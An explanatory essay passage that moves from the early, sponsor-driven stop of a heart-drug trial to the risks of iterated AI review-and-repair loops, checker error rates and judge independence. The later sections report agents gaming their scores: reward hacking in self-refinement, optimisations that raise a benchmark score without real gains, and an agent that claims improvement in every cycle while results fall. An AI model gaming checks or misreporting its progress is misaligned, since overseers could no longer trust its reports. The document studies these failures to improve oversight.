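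With more time, the trial might have brought its confidence interval inside the bounds. When two groups are the same size, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√n, where n is the number of events. With 729 events, this formula reproduces the published interval. If the hazard ratio had stayed at 1.02, about 930 events would have been enough. At the rate seen so far, two more years would have raised the total to about 1,200.

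But the hazard ratio could have changed had the trial continued. If the treatments were equal, the trial had roughly a two in three chance of showing equivalence by its planned end. If verapamil raised the rate of events by 10 percent, the chance was about one in three. About 40 percent of patients in each group had also stopped taking their assigned drug, which tends to make two treatments look more alike than they are. The sponsor therefore gave up a good chance of an answer by stopping early.

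### Two opposite claims from one result

Black told HealthDay that the trial had been "within a few events of showing with statistical significance" that verapamil was better. The published results look rather different:

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (below 1 favours verapamil) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 1.02 | 0.88–1.18 |
| Heart attack | 0.82 | 0.65–1.03 |
| Stroke | 1.15 | 0.90–1.48 |
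| Cardiovascular death | 1.09 | 0.87–1.37 |
| Death from any cause | 1.08 | 0.93–1.26 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 1.30 | 1.00–1.69 |
| Bleeding other than stroke | 1.54 | 1.16–2.04 |

Black's remark about "a few events" fits only the figure for heart attacks, and only in a narrow sense. The interval implies about 290 heart attacks, and about five more would have made the difference significant if all of them had occurred among patients on the standard drugs. If further heart attacks had divided between the groups in the same proportion as before, it would have taken about 100 more. Heart attacks were also only one part of the main outcome, and the results for strokes tended to favor the standard drugs. Picking the best-looking part after seeing them all makes it more likely that an apparent benefit is due to chance, much as repeated looks at the data do.

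Wellbery made the opposite mistake, writing that the results show verapamil "is not equivalent" to the standard drugs. CONVINCE neither established equivalence nor ruled it out. Most of the interval lies inside the agreed bounds, and a hazard ratio of exactly 1 is well within the interval.

### What the monitoring committee could do

HealthDay reported that only the monitoring board knew the results while the trial was running. According to the published accounts, the sponsor alone decided to close it.

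The interim results were confidential, so the company could not have stopped the trial because its drug was ahead or behind. The stop therefore did not select a lucky result the way stopping for benefit does. The estimate of 1.02 is imprecise, but the timing of the stop gives no reason to think it is biased.

The same confidentiality made it hard for the committee to argue for continuing. It could recommend that the trial go on but could not explain what two more years were likely to achieve without revealing the interim results. Black believed that the company would have carried on if it had known the results. Sharing them would have helped CONVINCE, but sharing interim results with sponsors would be a bad general policy, because sponsors would continue only the trials whose results favored their drugs.

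### The duty to participants

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the unfinished trial with an editorial by Bruce Psaty, a heart specialist, and Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor at the journal. They argued that medical research carries a social duty that "transcends quarterly business plans". Rennie told reporters that patients had given "their energy, their blood, their bodies" to the trial. A company that starts a trial takes on an obligation to them and their doctors, he said, and any company that buys it must fulfil that obligation.

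*Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency* (2026) sets out the general principle of research ethics behind this argument, that researchers may expose people to risk only if the knowledge gained could outweigh it. A trial yields that knowledge only if it collects enough data to answer its question. If the sponsor withdraws before then, participants have already taken the risk without the trial producing the knowledge that would justify it.

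CONVINCE was a fairly mild case, since every participant received a real treatment. Black said that patients had free drugs and medical care, and that most were understanding about the closure. But participants can have a legitimate complaint even if they weren't harmed. They agreed to help answer a question, and the sponsor stopped the trial for reasons unrelated to that question or to their safety.

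Michel Lièvre and colleagues called enrolment "a moral contract" that requires the study to do everything possible to make a patient's participation useful. *17-Hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prolong pregnancy after preterm rupture of the membranes* quotes them to explain why its investigators published results from only 12 women. Problems with the drug's manufacture and approval had ended the trial, and withholding the data would have wasted the little that the women had contributed.

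### The case for letting sponsors leave

A sponsor can reply that it has obligations to other patients too. Pharmacia could not recover the $50 million whatever it decided, so it had to judge whether two more years of CONVINCE were worth more than the best other use of the money they would cost, which might have been a trial of a more promising drug. Some sponsors also run out of money, and an insolvent company cannot pay for a trial even if it promised participants it would.

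FAME, the trial Lièvre and colleagues were writing about, tests this argument. It studied whether fluvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, prevents cardiovascular events in elderly people. Its sponsor stopped it because a trial of a rival statin was going to finish first, which reduced the commercial value of a good result. In *Societal responsibilities of clinical trial sponsors*, Evans and Pocock (2001) wrote that this was generally not a valid reason. They thought it reasonable to end a trial that could no longer answer its question, but FAME still could.

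They took the sponsor's position seriously, since one definitive trial might answer the question for all statins and weaken the case for paying for a second. They also asked whether FAME could have stopped recruiting, finished following its existing patients, and combined its data with the rival trial's. That seems the best compromise where possible, because it saves much of the cost and still uses participants' contributions. It would have helped CONVINCE less, because that trial had finished recruiting and needed only the follow-up.

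Others have proposed stopping trials when the money could do more good elsewhere. In a 2009 debate, *In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early*, opponents replied that only an overriding ethical reason, such as preventing harm, can justify giving up the knowledge for which participants took risks. They accepted harm, efficacy and futility as grounds for stopping. Their position seems too strict, since it could require a funder to finish a minor trial while a much more valuable one went unfunded. But a sponsor that stops a trial because the money could do more good elsewhere should have to say what the better use is, because nobody can judge that claim if the only explanation is "commercial reasons".

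### A recommendation to continue, and a leak

The monitoring committee's view is not on record for CONVINCE, but it is for ANTHEM-HFrEF, a trial of an implant that stimulates the vagus nerve in people with heart failure. The sponsor, LivaNova, planned to enrol 1,000 patients. Sensible Medicine's *When Sponsors Stop Trials Everyone Loses* describes how the committee reviewed the results after 500 patients, found that they met neither the condition for an early application to the FDA nor the one for futility, and recommended continuing. A few months later LivaNova did its own analysis and stopped enrolment at 532. The lead investigator, Marvin Konstam, said the reason was financial and had nothing to do with futility, safety or a fault in the device.

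Of the patients with the implant, 34.6 percent died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalised for heart failure, compared with 40.2 percent of those without it. The hazard ratio was 0.84, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.12, so the implant might have been quite useful or slightly harmful. As in CONVINCE, the result was inconclusive and could be interpreted more hopefully. The investigators added an unplanned analysis that favoured the implant, but it included quality-of-life ratings from patients who knew whether they had the implant.

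LivaNova's case also differs from CONVINCE. If LivaNova's analysis used the results by treatment group, its financial decision may have depended on how well the implant was doing. A sponsor that stops a trial because a modest benefit would not be profitable is stopping because of the results, even if it calls the reason financial.

A sponsor can also cause a trial to end early by disclosing its interim results. The FDA wanted evidence that naltrexone-bupropion, a drug for obesity, did not raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events too much, and set an upper limit of 1.4 for the relative risk. According to the NHS's *Effect of Naltrexone Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, the trial ended early because the company publicly disclosed interim results. Researchers could then no longer test the drug against the limit, and a new trial was needed. A committee cannot stop a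 sponsor that has obtained the results from publishing them, even if it keeps its own copy confidential.

### How often business decisions end trials

Industry sponsors now give business reasons for stopping trials early much more often than they did a decade ago. The Priority Review's *Among industry trials that gave a stop reason* (2026) analysed records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Among industry trials that ended early in 2025 with a stated reason, that reason was a sponsor or business decision in 63.5 percent (407 of 641), up from 31.5 percent (107 of 340) in 2016. The share with trouble enrolling participants as the stated reason fell from 31.8 to 12.3 percent over the same period.

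These are shares of the trials that stopped early, and most trials run to completion. Business decisions ended about 10 percent of all industry trials that were completed or stopped early in 2025, up from just under 3 percent in 2016.

Some of the increase probably comes from better reporting. Sponsors gave no reason for 127 of the 467 industry trials that ended early in 2016, compared with 11 of 652 in 2025. If all 127 had stopped for business reasons, the share in 2016 would have been 50 percent, and the rise would be much smaller but would not disappear. The mix of stopped trials has also changed, with many more small, early-phase studies. But in phase 3, the large late-stage trials that usually support approval, the share nearly doubled, from 25.8 percent in 2016–2019 to 51.1 percent in 2022–2025.

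Trials that sponsors stopped for their own reasons are hard to identify reliably. Sponsors explain the decision in their own words, and The Priority Review sorted these answers by keyword. In a check of 150 answers, the keyword method had labeled 26 as business reasons. Twenty of those labels were correct, counting every doubtful case as an error, and the method had missed two other business reasons. In 2025, 61 records gave only "Sponsor decision" as the reason. The sponsor formally makes the decision even when it follows its committee's advice, so that entry could cover almost any reason, including a safety problem.

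Sponsor or business decisions account for a smaller share of terminations when the figures include universities and public funders, because those sponsors have fewer commercial reasons to stop. Across all sponsors over the ten years to 2025, The Priority Review found that 18.3 percent of terminations with a stated reason were attributed to a sponsor or business decision and 40.4 percent to enrolment. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* (2026) covered 2,202 heart and circulation trials and found 11.9 percent for sponsor or business decisions and 43.0 percent for low recruitment.

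*General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued drug trials in China. The most common reason was a commercial or strategic decision, which ended 84 trials. Only 11 stopped on a monitoring committee's recommendation, mostly because of serious safety concerns. Many trials have no committee, so these figures are weak evidence of how well committees work, but they do show that trials often stop without a committee's recommendation.

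### What could bind a sponsor

A monitoring committee can protect a trial from people who would stop it because of its results, but not from a sponsor that stops paying, because the committee has no money, no staff at the hospitals and no supply of the drug. Making its advice binding would not change this, since a committee with full authority to order CONVINCE to continue would still have needed somebody to pay for it.

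An AI review loop depends on its operator as a trial depends on its sponsor. An independent checker can refuse to approve unfinished work, but it cannot keep the loop running after the operator cuts the budget.

The simplest proposal for trials is to have sponsors promise not to stop for commercial reasons. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, in *The Calcium Channel Blocker Verapamil (COVERA HS) For High Blood Pressure* (2003), wanted this promise in consent forms so that participants could sue if the sponsor broke it. By contrast, *Effects of a single dose of amisulpride on functional brain changes*, which describes a brain-imaging trial, allows the sponsor to stop "at any time for any reason", and lists an insufficient budget and insolvency as possible reasons. The sponsor must still document its reason and inform the ethics committee. An absolute promise would be hard for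 a small company to keep, and participants could recover little by suing a bankrupt one.

Money committed in advance would be more dependable. Ethics boards could check before a trial starts that the sponsor has enough money to finish it, which *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency* treats as part of their responsibility. A sponsor could also set aside the cost of following up every patient it enrols, in an account that a later owner could not use for anything else. This would have suited CONVINCE well. But tying up money for years makes trials more expensive to start, and some useful ones might never begin.

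Regulators have more leverage when they are giving the sponsor something. The FDA had granted LivaNova's implant a "breakthrough" designation, meant to bring promising devices to patients sooner. In an editorial on ANTHEM-HFrEF, Dhruva and Kadakia suggested that the FDA, as a condition of this designation, require sponsors of pivotal trials to agree beforehand on what grounds they may stop. The agreement would resemble a charter for the sponsor's own decisions. A company could still stop, but would find it harder to invent an acceptable reason afterwards.

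Disclosure is easier than any of these, and it could be much improved. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* found that 53 of 112 discontinued trials had no reason listed on the registry. Only 27 of those 53 listed a contact address, and when the researchers wrote to them, ten replied. A useful registry entry would state whether the sponsor had seen results by treatment group before it decided, what the monitoring committee had last recommended, and when the sponsor will publish the data. Readers could then tell a stop like CONVINCE's, which left the result imprecise, from one that may also have biased it.

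## When does another round of AI review and repair do harm?

An operator who keeps paying can let an AI loop retry until a checker passes the work. How safe this is depends on the checker's **false acceptance rate**, the probability that it passes work that is in fact invalid. Suppose the rate is 10 percent and the agent submits five invalid versions in a row. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

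1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

To keep the total risk at 5 percent over five looks, the checker would need a false acceptance rate of no more than about 1 percent at each look.

This resembles repeated significance testing of a useless drug, but a developer can't simply copy a trial's stopping boundaries. An agent rewrites its work between checks, often in response to the checker's comments, while a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Nobody knows in advance how strongly a checker's verdicts are correlated, as a statistician does for successive results in a trial. If all five verdicts depend on the same blind spot, the total risk stays at 10 percent. If the agent learns from each rejection how to satisfy the checker without fixing the work, the risk could exceed 41 percent.

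Trial boundaries also depend on a null distribution, the known spread of results that a useless drug produces by chance. No theory predicts what scores a checker will give to invalid work, so somebody has to measure them. *E-valuator* (2025) builds a sequential test for agents from two distributions of checker scores, one for runs that end correctly and one for runs that don't. The test limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however often it is applied. But if a developer estimates those distributions from past runs, the limit is reliable only while new runs resemble the old ones.

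### The ceiling on retries

The checker's errors limit how reliable accepted work can be, however many times the agent retries. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's attempts at a task are valid, and the checker passes all of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 100 attempts, 20 valid and 8 invalid ones pass, so 71 percent of accepted work is valid. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the share of accepted work that is valid.

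Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether weak models could match strong ones by trying again, as many researchers hoped at the time. They used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, and a larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models' accepted programs would have been correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

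Work accepted on later attempts is also less reliable, because the agent solves the easy tasks first. Suppose an agent's attempts are right 90 percent of the time on half its tasks and 5 percent of the time on the other half. With the same checker, 10 percent of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. By the fifth attempt, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and 66 percent of the programs that pass are wrong.

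Stroebl and colleagues found that the false positive rate rose with more attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. When they treated the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. When the harm was large enough, it was best not to try at all. These models are now old, so five is a poor guide for today's agents, but there is still a limit to what more attempts can achieve when a checker sometimes passes invalid work. This limit doesn't apply to a program that checks mathematical proofs, because it accepts only valid ones.

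### When repair breaks valid work

In those experiments every attempt started afresh. A review loop usually rewrites the same piece of work, so it can also destroy something that was already right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe such a loop with four probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| f | the checker passes invalid work (false acceptance) |
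| r | the checker fails valid work (false rejection) |
| α | a repair makes invalid work valid |
| β | a repair makes valid work invalid |

Suppose the loop repairs every piece of work in every round, whatever the checker says, and let Qₜ be the share that is valid after t rounds. A fraction 1 − β of the valid pieces survive the next repair, and a fraction α of the invalid ones become valid, so

Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ(1 − β) + (1 − Qₜ)α.

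Subtracting Qₜ gives the change in one round, (1 − Qₜ)α − Qₜβ. The first term is what repair gains and the second is what it destroys. They are equal when the valid share is

b* = α / (α + β).

Another round helps on average below b* and does harm above it. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) derive the same threshold in *Looping Is Not Reliability*.

A repairer with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 has a b* of 25 percent. If 80 percent of the work is valid at the start, one round leaves 36 percent valid (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2). The next leaves 27 percent, and further rounds bring the share towards 25 percent. But if only 10 percent is valid at the start, one round raises the share to 22 percent. The same repairer can therefore be worth using on bad drafts and harmful on good ones.

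The checker's error rates determine how well the loop can choose what to repair, although they do not appear in b*. Suppose the loop repairs only rejected work, and the checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of invalid work and wrongly rejects 10 percent of valid work. Out of 100 pieces, 80 of them valid, it rejects 18 invalid pieces and 8 valid ones. About 31 percent of the rejected work is then valid, which is above the break-even point of 25 percent, so repairing it does slightly more harm than good. The valid share of all the work falls from 80 to 78.8 percent. If the checker never rejected valid work, repairing the 18 invalid pieces would raise that share to 83.6 percent.

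### Estimating validity from votes

In real use nobody can observe whether a draft is valid, so VRR-Stop, the method Wu and colleagues propose, estimates the probability that it is. It has the checker vote on the same draft eight times. Each vote to accept multiplies the odds that the draft is valid by (1 − r)/f, and each vote to reject multiplies them by r/(1 − f). The loop stops if the resulting probability is at least b*. Otherwise, the agent repairs the draft and the checker votes again.

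In one set of experiments on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, 70 percent of first drafts were valid, f was 0.364 and r was 0.177. At these rates, a first draft with five votes to accept has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and one with four votes has a 27 percent chance. With the measured repair and damage rates, b* was 29 percent, which lies between these two values, so a single vote determines whether the loop stops or continues.

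Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the loop replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that received more votes. An agent correctly calculated a charge of 75 dollars, but the answer received only four of the eight votes. The repairer changed it to 40 dollars, which received six. With the rates above, the formula gives the wrong answer an 81 percent chance of being valid.

Such estimates are probably too confident, because the formula treats the eight votes as independent once the draft's validity is known. A checker that misreads a problem once may well misread it again. Even nine different models together provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The results from Wu and colleagues also hint at the problem. If their assumptions held, a rule that knew the true rates should on average do at least as well as no repair,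 but with Mistral-7B as both agent and checker, the rule finished with 46.7 percent valid work, compared with 50.7 percent without repair.

### When the loop cannot tell whether repair helps

VRR-Stop has to estimate its rates too. It infers f and r from the votes alone, by assuming that drafts fall into two groups, one that gets many acceptances and one that gets few. To estimate α and β, it needs up to 300 examples of work before and after repair, with each version labeled as valid or invalid.

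These estimates don't have to be accurate, because the decision depends only on the sign of the expected gain, (1 − b)α − bβ, where b is the estimated chance that the draft is valid. For Mistral-7B, the method underestimated f by 66 percentage points and still finished within half a point of the rule that used the true rates.

The sign is hard to determine when b is so close to b* that a small error can reverse it, or when the checker barely distinguishes valid from invalid work. Wu and colleagues measure this ability as J = 1 − f − r, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose votes carry no information. In their simulations, the estimated sign was wrong 18.3 percent of the time when both J and the margin between b and b* were small, but only 1.4 percent of the time when either was large.

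Llama 3 8B had a J of 0.03 and rejected 61 percent of valid work. VRR-Stop estimated that rate at 27 percent after 120 samples and 8 percent after 300, so more data made the estimate worse. The votes were so similar for both kinds of draft that the method could not tell valid drafts from invalid ones. It then treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept repairing correct answers. In the end, 22.3 percent of the answers were valid, compared with 80.3 percent of the first drafts.

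For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback, VRR-Guard, which needs no estimates of the rates. It keeps the best draft so far and replaces it only if a new draft gets at least five more votes, out of a possible eight. In the mathematics example, it would have kept the correct answer of 75 dollars, because that draft had four votes and the new one had only six. A draft with four votes can never be replaced, since a new one would need nine. With VRR-Guard, 79.3 percent of Llama's final work was valid, nearly as good as leaving the drafts alone. These results are somewhat flattering, because Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by trying different values on the same saved runs they report.

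### A 60.6-point gain over a sabotaged repairer

The table shows the percentage of valid final answers under each policy. In the "stress" rows, the repairer received a corrupted copy of the problem, while the checker saw the original:

| Setting | No repair | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary repair | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
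| Mistral-7B, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

The study's main result is in the second row, where VRR-Stop beat five fixed rounds by 60.6 points while using 0.72 rounds on average. Most of that gain arises because the five-round policy kept applying sabotaged repairs. Compared with no repair, VRR-Stop gained 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The experiment is good evidence that VRR-Stop can stop a loop whose repairer is broken, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary repairers do harm.

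With ordinary repair, Qwen2.5-3B fixed 42 percent of invalid answers in the first round and damaged 2 percent of valid ones, so b* was about 95 percent. Always running five rounds beat both stopping methods in this setting. Repair also did no harm on a multi-turn test of tool use, where it rarely changed whether the work was valid. But the success rate of ordinary repair fell to 3 percent by the fifth round, presumably because the easy errors had already been fixed. A rule based on the first round's rates will therefore overestimate what later rounds can achieve.

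A good checker does not help either if the loop ignores its results. Wu and colleagues used a checker with a J of 0.77 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Five fixed rounds still lowered validity from 79.8 to 15.0 percent, while VRR-Stop kept it at 79.8 percent.

### Damage without sabotage

AI models can do a lot of damage when making repairs, even when they identify the right problem. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked two small models to keep fixing bugs in 800 programs written for coding contests. The models received only the current code, without test results or a record of earlier changes.

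The rates depended heavily on how the model edited. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small change at a time, it broke correct code in 29 percent of rounds and repaired incorrect code in 6 percent, which implies a b* of 17 percent. When it started from incorrect programs and rewrote whole files, it broke correct code in 7 percent of rounds and repaired incorrect code in 10 percent, which implies a b* of 58 percent. Both results are for runs without random sampling. A developer would therefore have to measure these rates with the repairer set up as it will be in the loop.

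Test results help, but a model that has them can still break a correct program in the next revision. Gao and colleagues forced a 7-billion-parameter model to revise 30 Python functions three times each, over repeated runs. With up-to-date reports of failed tests, 82.0 percent of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3 percent after the second and 69.3 percent after the third. By then, 85.3 percent had been correct at some point, so the model had broken some programs that were already correct. When the model saw only whether the tests had passed, the three figures were 70.0, 70.0 and 72.0 percent. Gao and colleagues conclude that neither "more rounds help" nor "more rounds hurt" holds in general.

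Out-of-date feedback was especially harmful. One function had to encode text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. The model had corrected an earlier version that shifted them 12 places, but when it saw the old version's test report again, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. A 14-billion-parameter model broke 34 of 135 correct programs after out-of-date reports, and 4 of 135 after current ones. A loop that runs several reviewers in parallel could easily cause this by delivering a comment after the agent has already dealt with it.

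Loops that repair only failed work have a much better record. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran six programming workflows with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs after a failed compilation or test. Repairs after the first three or four added little, but average completion never fell from one repair to the next. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models that wrote logic programs improved from 54.6 to 78.0 percent on average when they could revise them.

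The model of Wu and colleagues explains the difference. If a loop stops as soon as work passes its tests, and those tests never fail valid work, the agent never revises a valid draft, so β doesn't matter. The remaining danger is accepting invalid work. Kiecker and colleagues mostly couldn't detect this, because their workflows usually counted a task as complete when it passed automated checks.

Keeping the last good version also protects valid work, but it can prevent some repairs. Gao and colleagues tested a guard that accepted a change only if it passed extra tests, and otherwise kept the earlier program. Among runs that started from correct code, the guard reduced the number that ended with broken code from 13 of 135 to none. Among runs that started from wrong code, successful repairs fell from 100 to 93. Neither study of guards used models as strong as those in current commercial coding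 agents, which may do less damage and make more successful repairs. The safer default is still to leave work alone once it has passed a trustworthy test, and to keep every earlier version that passed.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

A developer could detect harmful repairs from the checker's own scores over many tasks if the checker's error rates stayed constant and it did better than chance. In the earlier example, with both error rates at 10 percent, the share of work that the checker passes would fall from 74 to 39 percent as validity fell from 80 to 36 percent. For that share to stay at 74 percent, the false acceptance rate would have to rise from 10 to 65 percent.

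Another round can do harm when the agent revises its work to raise the checker's score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays over five rounds, with another copy of the model giving scores and advice. Human raters scored the essays by the same criteria. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation.

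The gap was clear when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they had seen different numbers. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without its history, gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the human ratings of its later essays were rising, so this failure may be milder in stronger models.

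More recent agents still drift in this way when they have a score to improve. In an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that 73.8 percent of optimisations to code for graphics processors raised the score without improving performance on the real task. The figure was 46.8 percent for a set of algorithm problems. A high score at the end of a loop is therefore weak evidence of quality if the agent spent the loop trying to raise it. A fresh judge that sees only the final version provides better evidence, and a fresh set of tests is better still.

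### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

Some loops stop when revisions no longer change much, without using scores. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this rule on a loop in which one model answers questions from supplied documents and another criticises the answers. The software converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between successive drafts. The loop stops when that distance stays below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds.

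On 60 test questions, this rule used 38 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than six fixed rounds. Its average quality score was 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a meaningful loss. A version that also consulted a judge after every round used more than twice as many tokens as the fixed rounds, with no gain in quality.

Stopping after the first draft saved 86 percent and had the highest average score of any practical rule. The answers were short, and a single draft was often enough. Choosing the best-scoring draft for each question in hindsight would have raised the average by 0.115. Part of that gain must be luck, because the same noisy judge both chose the drafts and measured their quality. No rule that Shrivastava tested could identify those drafts while the loop was running.

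Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but the proof depends on a maximum number of rounds and does not show that the answer is right. Drafts can stop changing because the agent has nothing left to fix, or because it cannot see what is wrong. In the bug-fixing experiments, some loops settled because the model proposed an edit to a line that did not exist. The software could not apply the edit, and the code stayed the same from then on.

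Other loops never settled. Wang-Lin and colleagues show Gemini removing a "+ 1" from a formula as a bug in one round and restoring it as a fix in the next. Some of these loops alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one. A rule that stops only when consecutive rounds produce identical code would never end such a loop, while a rule based on similar meaning might end it at either version, since the two differ by only a few characters.

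## Is a second AI model independent enough to decide?

The amount of change between two drafts doesn't show whether either is right, so something has to judge the content. Where no program can do that, developers often use a second model. Its independence depends on how it differs from the working agent. It may have a different prompt, a fresh context (the text a model has read so far), different training, different evidence or different incentives. The second model can differ from the agent in only one of these ways and be the same in all the others.

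### What the judge sees

In Claude Code's goal feature, the judge has its own prompt and is usually a different model from the agent's, by default Anthropic's small Haiku model. But the judge has no tools and reads only the conversation, so it shares the agent's context and evidence. To avoid one kind of stalemate, if the agent answers the judge for several turns in a row without using a tool, the software stops the loop and returns control to the user, with the goal still set.

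The "outcomes" feature in Anthropic's hosted agent service also separates the grader's context from the agent's. The user writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a grader checks the work against the rubric in its own context window so that the agent's choices do not influence it. If the work falls short, the agent revises it, for three rounds by default and 20 at most. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The feature adds both a rubric and a separate grader, so this figure does not show how much the separation contributed.

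In a third design, the judge gathers its own evidence. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic for coding runs that last hours. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. Before each stage of work in the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean. One stage had 27 criteria. This agreement resembles a trial's charter, which also sets the standard before there is a result to defend.

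### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request, for a program that makes retro video games, to a single agent and to the full three-role system. BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, citing Anthropic's post, reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost about $9, while the full system took six hours and cost about $200. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The game in the full system's version worked, though it had rough physics and a wall that the player couldn't jump over.

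The comparison used one run of each. The full system also had a planner, which turned the sentence into a specification with 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted. Nobody tested the single agent with a $200 budget. The comparison therefore supports the whole system but is little evidence of what the evaluator contributed on its own.

The evaluator also needed a lot of work before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, though he gives no measurements of either.

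When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, he dropped the stages and had the evaluator test the application only after the generator had finished building. He used this version to build music software that runs in a browser, which took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. But Anthropic's post recommends an evaluator only for work beyond what the current model can do reliably alone, and calls it "unnecessary overhead" on other tasks. That seems right, because an evaluator costs much the same whether or not there is anything to find. However, it is hard to know beforehand whether the model can do a task reliably, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide.

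### The progress mirage

The most direct test of what a judge needs to see is a small experiment from July 2026. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent and its task the same and changed only the checker that decided whether to accept each change. They use the term "progress mirage" for cases where a loop records progress that has not happened.

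The agent's task was to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would do so, based on four properties of the site: whether the page had a clear button to click, how large the page was, how many steps the sign-up took, and how long the text was. The same site always produced the same count, so any change in the count came from a change to the site.

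In each cycle the agent proposed one change. If the checker accepted it, the change went live. Otherwise the software restored the previous version. Park and Choi compared three checkers:

- The agent's own report, which passed any change that the agent had made and explained.
- A judge stronger than the agent, which read its summary, the full text of the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
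- The simulator's count, which passed a change only if sign-ups rose.

The experiment would have shown little if the agent could read or alter the count, so Park and Choi ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. The containers shared only the folder of website files, which the simulator could read but not change. The simulator's side also held a secret string. Before every run, the researchers confirmed that they could fetch the string, that the agent could not fetch it even with the exact address, and that the agent could not open the simulator's records. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

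Each checker governed three runs of six cycles. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups:

| | Agent's report | Strong judge | Simulator's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Highest sign-ups reached (average) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final sign-ups (average) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

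The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56 percent of them, so its report could not distinguish changes that worked from changes that didn't. In one run that relied on the agent's own report, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and adding a clear button. The next three added things that sound like good marketing, such as testimonials, and sign-ups fell to 91, yet the loop recorded all six changes as improvements.

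The judge's 44 percent is a share of the changes it accepted. The published rates imply that it accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements. With so few changes, a judge that accepted nine of the 18 at random would have done at least as well about a third of the time, so the experiment does not establish that the judge was better than chance.

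The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It approved a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change that made signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. One of its three wrong rejections was arguably right. The agent had removed a step that verified email addresses, and the judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts. The simulator counted those accounts as a gain of seven, so keeping a measurement out of the agent's reach doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing.

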